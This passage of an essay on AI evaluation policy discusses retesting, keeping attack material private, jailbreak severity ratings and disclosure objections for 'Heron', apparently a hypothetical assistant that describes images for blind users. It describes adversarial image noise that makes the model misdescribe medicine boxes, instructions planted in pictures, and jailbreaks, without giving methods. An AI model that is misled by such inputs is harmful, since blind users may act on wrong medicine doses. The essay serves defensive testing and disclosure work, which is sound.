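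The line about unfixed weaknesses is probably the most useful to a blind person, who learns not to rely on Heron for doses.

### When to test again

Goel and colleagues recommend a new evaluation after a model update, a change in how people use the system, or the appearance of a new class of attack. For Heron, that could mean a full retest when:

- its maker replaces or retrains the base model
- its maker changes the picture filter or the way the app resizes pictures
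- Heron gains a new power, such as sending email, that a planted instruction could exploit
- somebody credibly reports a kind of attack that the last test left out
- three months pass without any of these

A full test after every small update would be impractical, but a quick check could show when a full test is needed. Suppose Heron's maker attacked 200 new photographs with noise each week and ordered a full retest whenever Heron misdescribed 34 or more. If the true failure rate stayed at 12%, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a year. If an update raised the rate to 20%, the next check would catch it about 87% of the time. Smaller increases could go unnoticed for a while.

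### What stays private

Heron's maker would not publish the hostile pictures, the exact requests, the code that calculates the noise or the settings of its filters. The university laboratory would hold the pictures, requests and code, and an auditor or another affected provider could ask to see them. Some of the test should also stay hidden from Heron's own engineers. MLCommons does this in its ordinary safety test by giving developers 12,000 practice prompts and keeping another 12,000 for the official score.

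The maker could still say how serious a flaw is if it keeps the flaw private. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives each jailbreak up to three points for how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. A similar rating for image attacks would also have to cover harm to the user, because noise on a medicine box can harm the user without giving an attacker new abilities.

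### Objections

Heron's page could mislead people even if every number on it were correct. A customer might compare its 18% with a rival's 10%, when Heron had allowed ten attempts and the rival only one. Standard attacks and a standard number of attempts would fix that, but providers could then train their systems to resist those particular attacks. Part of the test would have to stay the same from year to year to allow comparison, and the rest would have to change so that providers couldn't train for it.

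The laboratory is also less independent than it appears. Heron's maker can't edit the findings, but it can hire a more lenient laboratory next time. A regulator or an industry fund could assign the laboratory instead, but that would cost more and take longer, and the provider might have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

Some providers would object to listing weaknesses they can't fix, because attackers will read the list and an injured customer's lawyer might too. Attackers would learn from the wording above that some noise works, but not how to make it. The legal worry is more serious, since a provider that admits a flaw could be worse off in court than one that never looked for flaws. Legislators could protect honest disclosures, as California already does for statements about catastrophic risk.

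The burden on small providers may be the strongest objection. With the comparison runs, Heron's test could take about 16,000 conversations, which would cost only $1,600 at ten cents each. Writing 300 scenarios, calculating noise and checking the judge would cost more, because this skilled work might take a team several weeks. OpenAI could easily absorb that cost, but a company with five employees might drop the image feature or quietly skip the test.

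A small company that builds on another company's model could reuse its supplier's results and test only what it has changed. It could also buy a shared test, such as the service MLCommons plans to offer. Basing the duty to publish on what people use the product for would make more sense than exempting every small company. An exemption would be simpler, but a pharmacy's chatbot with a few thousand users may read more medicine boxes than a general assistant with far more users. Small providers could instead publish a shorter page that covers only their riskiest use.
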